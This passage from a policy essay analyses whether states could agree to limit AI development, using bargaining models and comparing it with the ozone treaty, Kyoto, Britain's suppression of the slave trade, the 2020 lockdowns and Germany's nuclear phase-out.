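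The United States and China made modest progress. In September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met again on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, the US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

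Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Nothing they have announced so far limits how capable AI models may become or would do much to slow either country's economic growth.

### Voters who expect to lose

Economic growth does not automatically win support for AI. Despite economic growth, American voters gave Congress to the opposition in November, and Texas and Georgia elected governors who had campaigned partly on pausing data centres.

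One reason is that many people had gained little from the growth. Total wages, adjusted for inflation, rose only 0.6% over the year, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. AI companies also compete with everyone else for workers and materials. Computer prices, which had been falling for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Rainey reports that investment in housing fell by 3.3% as data centres displaced home building.

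AI may also have made borrowing more expensive. The National Memo reports that most observers blame AI spending for most of a one-percentage-point rise in the government's ten-year borrowing rate, but it presents that explanation as uncertain. If mortgage rates rose as much, from 6% to 7%, a new 30-year loan of $300,000 would cost about $200 more a month. The CFC industry was far too small to affect mortgage rates. AI's size gives it more defenders, but it also means AI can hurt people with no connection to the industry.

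In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that big majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

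Voters also acted on these views. By one count, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states, and voters sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota (The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). Communities that hold such votes are probably more hostile to data centres than most. Data centres were unpopular in a pre-election poll of Wisconsin voters, but respondents cared more about the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

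Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to win races despite their ample funding. Some business leaders also want limits. One group of them, the Leadership Now Project, has called for the government to have the power to stop companies from releasing models that could cause a catastrophe.

### The Texas pause

In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until regulators had audited them, although he had earlier said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". The decision followed months of local protests about electricity, water and pollution. In September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

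Governor Abbott's pause on data centre approvals was weaker than it sounded. It could delay about 300 large data centres but did not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). After campaigners found that the agency was still approving some permits, the agency shut down its automated filing system. Gina Hinojosa, who had said the pause existed "in name only", beat Abbott in the election on 3 November.

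The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before the release of the grid operator's findings, which are due on 10 December. Kern reports that the first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has promised to stop data-centre projects until the legislature passes stricter laws.

Texas politicians were willing to put billions of dollars of investment at risk when enough voters objected. But most of the protesters wanted to protect their water supply and keep their electricity bills down rather than prevent superintelligence. Texas already requires large new electricity users to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. If stricter such rules satisfied the protesters, companies could keep building more powerful AI, in Texas or elsewhere.

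## The range of agreements that all sides would accept

A government that wants to limit AI still has to find terms that other governments will accept. The bargaining space is the set of agreements that every necessary party prefers to having no agreement. In a simple model, a state is willing to join if

*h* + *p* ≥ *f* + *e*

Here *h* is the harm the agreement spares the state, *f* is the benefit the state forgoes, and *e* is its share of the cost of inspections and other enforcement. The side payment *p* is any money, technology or access the state receives for joining, and it is negative for a state that provides them instead.

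Suppose two states are negotiating and enforcement is free. A limit would spare state A harm worth 10 but take away benefits worth 4. It would spare state B harm worth only 3 and take away benefits worth 5. Without a payment, B would lose 2 by joining, so it would refuse. A would gain 6, so it could pay B to join. Any payment between 2 and 6 would leave neither state worse off.

| | Harm avoided (A, B) | Forgone benefit (A, B) | Payments both accept |
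|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 to 6 |
| Only the sacrifices grow tenfold | 10, 3 | 40, 50 | None |
| Harms and sacrifices both grow tenfold | 100, 30 | 40, 50 | 20 to 60 |

When only the sacrifices grow tenfold, the two states together avoid harm worth 13 and give up benefits worth 90. A payment moves money between them without adding to the total, so no payment can make the deal acceptable to both. No acceptable deal remains once the sacrifices have grown by about 44%, from a total of 9 to 13.

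Whether there is a deal that all sides would accept depends on how much harm it would prevent relative to what they would give up, not on the size of the market. That ratio was very high for the ozone treaty. The EPA forecast that the benefits for the United States would be about 170 times the costs.

Larger stakes can still cause practical trouble. In the last row of the table, A has to pay at least 20 instead of 2, and its legislature might refuse to send that much money abroad even though A would gain from the agreement. But enforcement costs may not grow with the stakes. If inspections cost each state 1, they halve the original range, to between 3 and 5, but narrow the larger range only slightly, to between 21 and 59.

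### Keeping the agreement

A state that secretly breaks a limit can recover its forgone benefit while everyone else complies. The risk of punishment deters it if

*q* × *L* > *g*

where *g* is the gain from cheating, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is what the state loses if that happens. If B would gain 5 by cheating and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the loss has to exceed 10. If B would gain 50, the loss has to exceed 100.

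Some of this loss comes from the collapse of the agreement itself. Suppose the numbers in the original example are yearly amounts and A pays B 4 a year, so each state gains 2 a year. If B cheats for one year, it gains 5, but then the agreement ends for good. At a discount rate of 10%, the gains B loses are worth 20 today, so B does better by complying. If harms, sacrifices and the payment all grow tenfold, B would gain 50 by cheating and lose 200, so it still complies.

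If only the sacrifices increase, the agreement becomes fragile before it becomes unacceptable. If they grow by 40%, there is still a deal that all sides would accept, but an equal split leaves each state a gain of only 0.2 a year, worth 2 today. B could gain 7 from a year of cheating, which is more than the agreement is worth to it.

With AI, a state might gain much more by cheating than it gives up by complying. If every state keeps to a limit, each loses some output but none falls behind the others. A state that secretly trains a better model recovers that output and also gains a lead over its rivals, perhaps a military one. Secretly making CFCs only gave a country cheap refrigerant. The penalties for breaking an AI agreement might therefore have to grow faster than the output states give up by complying.

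Inspectors would also have a harder job under an AI agreement than under the ozone treaty. Scientists can check reports under the ozone treaty by measuring chemicals in the air. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members discussed why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than reported emissions can explain. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, they asked for more scientific analysis but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. An AI training run leaves nothing in the air to measure, so inspectors would have to look for chips, data centres and electricity use.

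Finke assumes that states would comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations. He mentions a stronger method, in which signatories hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding them. A state that cheated would lose the computing power it wanted to use, so the penalty would grow with the temptation to cheat. Finke deliberately plans for a world without such a system.

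### Disagreement about harms and benefits

States act on their own estimates of harm and benefit. In the example, B may put the harm at only 3 because it considers the danger smaller than A does. If B came to share A's view and put the harm at 10, it would join without a payment. Good evidence could therefore replace a side payment, but B may distrust evidence from a rival. B also has a reason to keep sounding doubtful, because doing so could earn it a payment.

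Exaggerated hopes can also prevent a deal. If B believes, even wrongly, that a limit would cost it 12 rather than 5, it will demand at least 9. A will pay no more than 6, so the deal fails.

Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they see and which methods could reduce them. He expects many contradictory answers at first, though perhaps also some surprising agreement between the two countries. A survey would be cheap, but governments would not learn from it how much economic growth they would be giving up.

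### The Multilateral Fund

Developing countries had used few CFCs by 1987, but they expected to need many more refrigerators. China and India would not ratify the Montreal Protocol until industrial countries agreed to help pay for the switch away from CFCs. The resulting Multilateral Fund started work in 1991 with a budget of $160 million for three years. From 1994 to 2023, its three-year budgets ranged from $450 million to $573 million.

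The budget for 2024–2026 was $965 million, but $428.7 million of that was left over from the previous period or still due from it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. For 2027–2029, members agreed in Kigali on $695 million, including $335 million carried over. New contributions fall from about $526 million to $360 million.

The fund has given $4.5 billion in grants to 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. That is about $425,000 per project and $130 million a year. The total is only about 2% of Sunstein's rough estimate of the worldwide cost of giving up CFCs, even though the fund has also paid to replace other chemicals. The payments could be this small partly because industrial countries, which used most of the CFCs, paid their own costs.

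The fund pays "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty. Under its rules for HFCs, the Multilateral Fund (2025) can cover new equipment, patents, the profit a chemical maker loses when it closes a plant, and compensation for the plant's workers. In the example, this amounts to paying B the full benefit of 5 that it gives up. B then gains the full 3 from the harm it avoids, and A still gains 1.

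A fund like this needs protection against inflated claims. A factory that makes household refrigerators can normally get at most $13.76 for each kilogram of HFC it stops using, so one that used 50 tonnes a year could get up to $688,000. Factory capacity added after a cut-off date does not qualify, since companies might otherwise build plants to be paid for converting them. Countries receive the money in instalments and have to report on earlier work before they get more, so they risk losing later payments if they break the rules.

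Working out fair payments took a long time even for refrigerants. The fund's executive committee, where industrial and developing countries have equal numbers of seats, discussed the HFC guidelines from 2017 until December 2024 and still left some questions open.

Raising the money is also difficult. Before the Kigali meeting, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that the treaty's expert panel had estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. Members agreed on roughly half of that.

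### Trade restrictions on outsiders

A country that stayed out of the ozone treaty would still benefit when other countries stopped using CFCs. The treaty made staying out less attractive by restricting trade. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. From 1993, they also could not export CFCs to non-members, or import refrigerators, car air conditioners and certain other products containing CFCs from them. McDonald had thought that members might also ban imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, but they decided that this was impractical. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

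For example, suppose A and its allies already have a limit, which spares B harm worth 2 whether or not B joins. Joining would spare B only 1 more and cost it 5, so B would need a payment of at least 4. If staying out also cost B 4 in lost trade, it would join without any payment.

A trade threat costs the members little money if it works, because once every country has joined there is nobody left to punish. It also stops companies from escaping the limit by moving their factories to a non-member. But it depends on the members having markets or supplies that outsiders need. And unlike a payment, which compensates a country for joining, a threat can push a country into an agreement that leaves it worse off than no treaty would.

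### What payments for AI would have to be worth

On the earlier assumptions, a two-year delay to better models would cost the world $0.48 trillion if AI would eventually add 1% to output, and $3.36 trillion if it would add 7%. China produces about 17% of world output, so its proportional share of the loss would be roughly $80 billion in the first case and $570 billion in the second. Those amounts are 18 and 127 times the total the Multilateral Fund has granted.

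China would need that much only if it saw no danger in AI, since any harm it expected to avoid would reduce the payment it needed. Even so, a payment of even $40 billion from the US Congress to its main rival is hard to imagine. Americans might also think China should pay them, since Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and the United States would lose that lead under a cap. The two countries are more likely to offer each other matching restraint, or concessions on something else.

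Payments look more feasible for smaller countries. For an economy of $500 billion, the same two-year delay would cost $2 billion or $14 billion. If the agreement gave the country better access to the models it still allowed, and this raised output by 0.2%, or $1 billion a year, the gain would cover the smaller loss after two years.

But access counts towards this only if the country could not have had it otherwise. AI companies already sell their models in most of the world, so a treaty that promised the same service at the same price would add almost nothing. Cheaper computing power would be worth more, as would a guarantee that no foreign government could cut off the service.

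AI companies could also agree to share their profits. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) discusses a "windfall clause", in which developers promise in advance to distribute any profits above 1% of world output, now about $1.2 trillion a year. A strict limit on AI would probably keep profits far below that threshold, so the clause could not pay for the limit. But the clause might reassure countries that they would share in the gains after the limit ended.

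### Chips as a threat and as a payment

Restricting chip sales is the closest equivalent to the ozone treaty's trade rules. For a country that cannot make advanced chips, losing access to them could be much worse than accepting a cap on training. In the calculation above, the cap blocks a fifth of AI's gain, while losing all access to AI chips, including those in other countries' data centres, would block most of it. The threat could therefore persuade the country to join, provided it could not buy chips from another non-member.

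The threat is weaker against China, which makes some of its own AI chips and already faces American restrictions on buying better ones. The United States could offer to lift those restrictions, but chips good enough to persuade China to agree would also help it break the agreement. Inference-only chips, which the Berkeley researchers proposed for their pause, would reduce this problem if nobody could adapt them for training.

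Dasdan thinks chip controls would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computing power a given model requires by two thirds each year. After two years, a training run just under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as good as one that takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The signatories would have to keep lowering the ceiling or restrict research, and either would mean giving up more.

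### An agreement that can end

How long an agreement lasts affects how much states expect to lose by it. If a limit costs a state 1 unit a year and the discount rate is 5%, the present value of that cost is 20 units for a permanent limit and about 4.3 for a five-year one. The shorter limit will also prevent less harm, unless researchers use the five years to make AI safer.

Finke's paper is about this choice. In his scenario, China and the members of NATO sign the cap and raise it each time they meet a "relaxation condition". He looked at eight earlier treaties or pairs of treaties, including the ozone agreements, and found that none defined when its purpose would be fulfilled. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. A country can leave the ozone treaty after four years by giving a year's notice, but no country has done so.

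Finke thinks a good condition tracks the real danger, lets everyone verify whether the signatories have met it, leaves states enough control over their own affairs, and has worked in earlier treaties. He rates the options as follows.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
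| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing the cap, but it is hard to test. Finke describes an AI system that people attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If a treaty had required only the first test, the signatories would have relaxed the cap too early.

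A condition of this kind can help states that disagree about the danger sign the same agreement, as long as they trust the test. A government that thinks AI is nearly safe will expect the test to be passed soon and the limit to cost little, while a more worried government will expect the limit to last as long as the danger does.

Finke expects accuracy to matter more when signatories hope for larger benefits from AI, because ending the limit at the right time is then worth more. By the figures above for a two-year delay, each month of unnecessary restriction would cost the world $20 billion if AI added 1% to output and $140 billion if it added 7%. While companies tried to pass the test early, opponents of AI could try to keep the limit in place, for example by deliberately causing incidents.

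Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the signatories could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, and signatories would need time to respond if an outsider started to build one.

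The ending is the weakest part of this plan. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a state that wants to resume development can refuse both the proposed conditions and the extension. Finke warns that under a fixed time limit, companies would use the final years to prepare for faster development and would lobby against renewal, but his own plan has the same problem. He suggests that the consent of only some signatories could be enough, but a major power might then refuse to join.

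The four-month notice period is also short for a signatory that already has data centres. It could plan a larger training run during those months and start as soon as the period ended, while a rival without spare chips was still building.

Finke's largest assumption is that the states have already agreed to a cap. He also assumes they all expect AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time, and he includes no side payments. In the example, B loses 2 by joining. With side payments, A could compensate B, but without them an exit clause would have to solve the problem alone.

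### Whether economic value makes coordination harder

Dasdan argues that AI will be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it has both military and economic value. Economic competition would still push governments to develop AI if they settled their military rivalry, and military competition would keep them going even if companies agreed to slow down.

Dasdan's argument rests on five conditions. Many actors decide independently, each can either hold back or race ahead, and racing harms the others. Each actor does better by racing, whatever the others do. All would be better off if everyone held back. Nobody can enforce an agreement. Dasdan proves that everyone races when all five conditions hold, and concludes that a solution has to remove at least one.

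The proof is sound but assumes the most disputed point, that racing is always the better choice. Dasdan also writes that the winner of a race would probably deploy an unsafe system, so even winning has a negative expected value. If so, a state whose rivals are holding back might do better to hold back too. Suppose building advanced AI alone brings a state 4 in benefits but exposes it to an expected harm of 10, so it should not build. If a rival is building anyway, most of the harm will happen regardless, and the state would gain by building too. With these payoffs, mutual restraint can last if each side trusts the other to keep to it.

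Dasdan could reply that a state racing alone would have time to be careful and might win safely. That is possible, but the result would then depend on how dangerous AI is and what governments believe about it, neither of which can be determined from the proof.

Dasdan also scores each of the five conditions from 10 (low) to 10,000 (extreme), then multiplies the scores and takes the fifth root to get a "Tragedy Index". Advanced AI scores 3,981, while climate change and nuclear rivalry score 1,000 each. AI's score is only about four times as high as the others, though the paper describes the difference as orders of magnitude. Even this fourfold difference depends on each step up the scale multiplying the score by ten, a choice Dasdan concedes is "somewhat arbitrary". If each step doubled the score instead, AI would score about 1.5 times as high as the other two.

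It is also unclear how much the size of AI's economic value matters in this theory. Dasdan says the result holds even if AI brings only modest gains, because no company can risk giving up a small advantage that its competitors have. If so, CFCs should have caused the same problem. In 1987, many countries and companies were making separate decisions, each could profit by selling more CFCs, and there was no world government to stop them. The Montreal Protocol changed those incentives with payments and trade restrictions. Dasdan mentions the treaty only as a subject for future research.

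Another of Dasdan's measures supports the point about ratios. It divides an actor's gain from cheating by its gain from mutual cooperation, and a higher result means cooperation is harder. For state B in the yearly example, the result is 5 divided by 2, or 2.5. If all the stakes grow tenfold, it is 50 divided by 20, still 2.5. If only the sacrifices grow, by 40%, it rises to 35.

Dasdan's main real-world evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Countries fighting for survival are the least likely to accept limits on a useful weapon, so the war is weak evidence about what governments would accept in peacetime.

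The argument is strongest on cheating. The same model can help an economy and an army, so a country could strengthen both by secretly breaking a limit, and inspectors could not ban the military use without also banning the civilian one. Dasdan predicts that voluntary pauses will not happen or will collapse quickly, and says a verified pause of at least a year by the main developers would prove the theory wrong. Anthropic's delay in 2026 lasted six weeks, which is far too short to meet that test.

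## When states have accepted or refused costly restraint

If larger sacrifices make restraint less likely, states should mostly have accepted limits that required small sacrifices and refused those that required large ones. Four cases provide a rough test of this prediction. The United States refused the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Britain spent 60 years suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, most governments closed much of their economies in 2020, and Germany gave up nuclear power.

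### The Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The American target was 7%. President Clinton's government signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

Sunstein argues that the United States accepted the ozone treaty and rejected Kyoto because Americans expected to gain from one and lose from the other. The EPA estimated that the cuts agreed at Montreal would have brought the United States $1,373 billion in benefits, far more than they cost, even if no other country had made them. Influential analyses of Kyoto suggested that the United States would lose even if every country complied.

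Forecasts of the American cost varied widely. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration expected the average family's energy bill to rise by $70 to $110 a year, which comes to about 0.1% of GDP across all households. An industry-funded study put the loss at $300 billion, about 3% of GDP. Sunstein considers that figure wildly inflated but notes that it received a lot of publicity.

The economists Nordhaus and Boyer put the most likely total discounted cost at $325 billion. That is about 3% of one year's GDP at the time, compared with 0.5% for the EPA's estimate of the Montreal Protocol's cost. At a 5% discount rate, it is equivalent to paying $16 billion a year forever, or 0.16% of GDP. Almost everyone would have paid part of it, because almost everyone buys fuel and electricity.

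Many of the countries that accepted Kyoto targets gave up little. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen 30% below that as its economy shrank. It could sell the unused allowance to other countries. Germany promised an 8% cut when its emissions were already down 10% because East German industry had collapsed.

Europe also had more to lose from climate change. Orszag and Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, list estimates of the damage from 2.5°C of warming: 0.45% of GDP for the United States, 0.22% for China, 2.83% for Europe and 4.93% for India. Russia would gain 0.65%. These estimates fit most countries' positions on Kyoto, but not India's. India refused any target despite having the most to lose, though it was much poorer and had produced little of the pollution.

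Orszag and Dinan think the estimates leave out much of the reason to act, because they turn a small chance of disaster into a modest, certain loss. For example, a 2% chance of losing 25% of world income becomes a loss of 0.5%. People who buy fire insurance pay more than their average loss from fires, and a government might likewise pay more than 0.5% to avoid the disaster. The same averaging can make a possible catastrophe from AI look like a small loss.

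Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, rejects Sunstein's explanation. Magraw, a US government official for most of the period, says that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in American policy. Government departments had different aims and legal duties, and the Clean Air Act barred the EPA from basing decisions on such analysis.

Magraw blames politics instead. The Bush administration had close ties to the oil industry and disliked binding international law. When one of Magraw's staff asked Bush why he would not sign Kyoto, he reportedly answered, "It wouldn't be cool." Congress was bitterly partisan and hostile to regulation, and the Senate had failed to approve the Law of the Sea treaty even though industry, environmentalists and the security establishment all supported it.

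The Law of the Sea is a good counterexample to the idea that senators reject only expensive treaties. But most of Magraw's list concerns the Bush years, and the Senate had turned against Kyoto before negotiators finished it. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries over the same period. The resolution mentioned lost jobs and higher energy prices. Senators can worry about costs without reading a formal analysis, and Sunstein claims only that a rough sense of the costs influenced them.

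The Montreal half of the comparison is also disputed. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, says that cost-benefit analysis did not decide American policy on ozone either. In his account, a coalition of scientists and officials from the EPA, NASA, the State Department and the UN pushed for strict limits and won despite resistance from the White House. European opposition to strict limits softened after Greens entered the German parliament.

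Sunstein and Grundmann rely on the same book by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Sunstein uses its account of the White House economic study that helped to settle the argument, and Grundmann uses its account of the coalition. Both accounts can be true, since officials who already want a limit can use a favourable study to win over their colleagues.

Grundmann also concedes that cost mattered after the agreement. Companies quickly found substitutes for CFCs, so countries could do more than they had promised. He saw no such prospect for climate targets. On this view, low costs are a better explanation for the ozone treaty's success than for governments' decision to sign it.

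### Britain and the slave trade

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to free the empire's slaves in 1833. Until 1867 Britain also used its navy, money and diplomats to stop other countries from trading in slaves. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that all this cost Britain an average of 1.78% of national income a year for 60 years, or more than one full year's income in total.

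| Source of loss, 1808–1867 | Share of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |

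The rows add up to 1.95%, 0.17 points more than the stated total. The difference equals the loss of exports to West Africa, so the total may already include that loss under the slave trade.

Taxpayers, sugar buyers, merchants and manufacturers, including many abolitionists, all paid for Britain's effort to end the slave trade. About 5,000 British people died in it, mostly of disease. In the 35 years after Britain ended its own slave trade, sugar production in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly 25%, while competing slave economies more than tripled theirs. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850.

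The historian Alan Lester objects to how people use the 1.78% figure. Campaigners for a memorial to the Royal Navy's anti-slavery squadron have cited roughly 2% of GDP as the cost of the squadron alone. Lester points out that only the 0.05% in the first row covers suppression, and that most of the rest is income Britain might have earned if it had kept trading in slaves and using their labour. Biggar (2024), who supports the memorial, cites the historian David Eltis's minimum of £250,000 a year for suppression. That was about 0.07% of national income in the early 1830s, close to the table's 0.05%.

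Lester is right about the squadron. But lost income belongs in the cost of restraint, just as the benefits of unbuilt models belong in the cost of a limit on AI. The 1.78% total may still be too high, because merchants who lost trade did not lose the same amount of income. A merchant who could no longer sell £100 of cloth to slave traders lost only £5 if another customer would pay £95. If the trade figures are sales rather than profits, 1.78% is much too high. Some of the compensation also just moved money between British people, since many slave owners lived in Britain. The true cost was therefore probably well below 1.78%, though far above 0.05%.

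Kaufmann and Pape explain the policy mainly by religion and party politics. Its core supporters were Protestants outside the established Church, such as Methodists and Baptists, who regarded slavery as one of several national sins for which God would punish England. The three largest of these groups made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% in the mid-1830s, but the main parties were so evenly balanced that these Protestants' votes could decide who governed. They helped the Whigs win in 1832 and got emancipation the next year.

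Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study of votes in Parliament on whether to end the patrols. The economic historians Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main factor in support for the patrols. Lester, by contrast, emphasises that the politicians Kaufmann and Pape studied acted to stay in power. The two explanations are compatible, since politicians gained from supporting abolition only because enough voters cared about it.

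Britain also paid £20 million, about 5% of a year's GDP, to slave owners, who were best placed to object. The freed slaves received none of it. Parliament expected to need a 4% tax rise for ten years to pay for this, when the national debt was already more than twice the country's yearly income.

But there was a limit to what Britain would pay to oppose slavery. Import duties that protected sugar grown without slaves cost consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, or roughly 1% of national income. Parliament then removed the protection, allowing slave-grown sugar to be sold in Britain on equal terms. In 1850 it voted to keep the African patrols, which cost far less.

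Britain's sacrifice did not stop the slave trade quickly. The navy captured about 1,600 slave ships carrying 150,000 people, but slavers could avoid British searches by sailing under another country's flag. Slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. According to Marginal Revolution and to Eltis, whom Lester quotes, the patrols themselves achieved little, and the big change came when Brazil enforced a ban from 1850, partly under British pressure. Martinez's *Slave Trade on Trial* gives a central role to treaties and the courts that enforced them.

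### The economic closures of 2020

In March and April 2020, most governments closed schools and many businesses, and told people to stay at home to slow the spread of Covid-19. World output fell by about 3% that year. American GDP fell by about 2% when it would normally have grown by about 2%, so Jones puts the loss at 4%.

Much of that loss, however, came from people staying at home out of fear rather than from the closures. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) used phone location records to compare visits to businesses in neighbouring American areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and the legal restrictions explained only seven of those points. If the restrictions caused the same share of the fall in GDP, they cost the United States about 0.5% of a year's output. School closures may have added losses that GDP does not include, such as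 lower future earnings for the children.

Workers in restaurants, hotels and shops lost the most. American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to almost 15% in April. Congress responded with a $2.2 trillion package, about 10% of GDP, that included payments to households, loans to businesses and extra unemployment benefits. The package paid people to accept the closures, and because the government borrowed the money, voters did not have to fund it immediately.

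People accepted the closures largely because they could see hospitals in northern Italy and New York running out of room, and anyone might need a bed within weeks. Governments also presented the measures as temporary, and most American states lifted their stay-at-home orders within about two months. Support weakened as restrictions returned or dragged on.

Countries did not need a treaty to impose these restrictions. A government that closed restaurants protected its own people immediately, whatever its neighbours did, and a rival that stayed open gained sales but also had more infections. The United States was in a similar position on CFCs.

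### Germany's exit from nuclear power

German nuclear plants produced about 22% of the country's electricity in 2010. A centre-left government had decided a decade earlier to phase them out, but in 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within days Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down, and in June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022.

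*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the closures cost about $12 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of German GDP. More than 70% of this came from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. The rest, about 0.1% of GDP, was mostly the higher cost of producing or importing power. The paper found that even the highest estimates of the benefits, from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste, were much smaller than the costs.

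Germany's nuclear phase-out harmed electricity customers, reactor owners and people living downwind of coal plants. The owners sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. Foreign power producers gained some sales, but Germany did not fear that France would overtake it by keeping its own reactors.

The German public had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, and Fukushima made the danger vivid. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough votes to lead a German state for the first time. The deaths from coal were much less visible, because nobody can tell which heart patient would have lived in cleaner air. Germany also had other ways to make electricity, and most reactors had years left to run, so nobody had to go without power.

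When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022 and energy prices soared, giving up nuclear power became more expensive for Germany. The government postponed closing its last three reactors, but only until April 2023.

### Whether cost predicts the outcome

| Case | Estimated cost, share of national income | Length | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, United States | 0.16% a year, with forecasts from 0.1% to 3% | Five-year target period, with more to follow | Refused |
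| Slave trade, Britain | At most 1.8% a year | 60 years | Accepted |
| Closures of 2020, United States | About 0.5% of one year for the rules, 4% for the whole pandemic | Months | Accepted |
| Nuclear exit, Germany | 0.3% a year | Permanent | Accepted |

On these estimates, the only limit a government refused had the lowest annual cost. A two-year delay to better AI models would cost 0.2% or 1.4% of world output a year on the earlier assumptions. That is within the range of costs that states have accepted, so a high cost does not rule out restraint.

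Cost still influenced how far governments went. Britain dropped the sugar duties but kept the patrols, Germany postponed its last closures when energy became scarce, and American negotiators at Kyoto fought for emissions trading because it would make the cuts cheaper. Comparing decisions within one country is more informative than comparing the four cases, because the politics and the danger vary less. These decisions support a weaker version of the claim, in which a higher cost makes a limit looser, later or shorter-lived.

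Four cases cannot support a general rule. If cost, visible harm, duration and gains to rivals can each be high or low, there are 16 possible combinations, and four cases cover at most four. The cost figures are also not fully comparable, because the Kyoto figure is a forecast and the others are estimates made afterwards.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. If a sacrifice is obviously too large, nobody drafts the treaty, and there is no refusal to study. Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear case, Britain's, of a state making a large sacrifice for a moral cause abroad. By comparison, rich countries' development aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23% of national income from 1975 to 1996. Such cases seem to be rare, which is some evidence for the original claim, at least when most of the benefit goes to foreigners.

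### Where AI resembles each case

People can confuse the effect of cost with the effects of other factors that often accompany it. The Kyoto Protocol was expensive, for example, but the harm it addressed was also distant and rivals were exempt from its limits.

| Factor | Kyoto | Slave trade | 2020 closures | Nuclear exit | Limit on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Low | Well known but far away | High | High after Fukushima | Low for a catastrophe |
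| Temporary sacrifice | In form only | No | Yes | No | Depends on the limit |
| Gain to rivals | High | High | Low | Low | High if they do not join |

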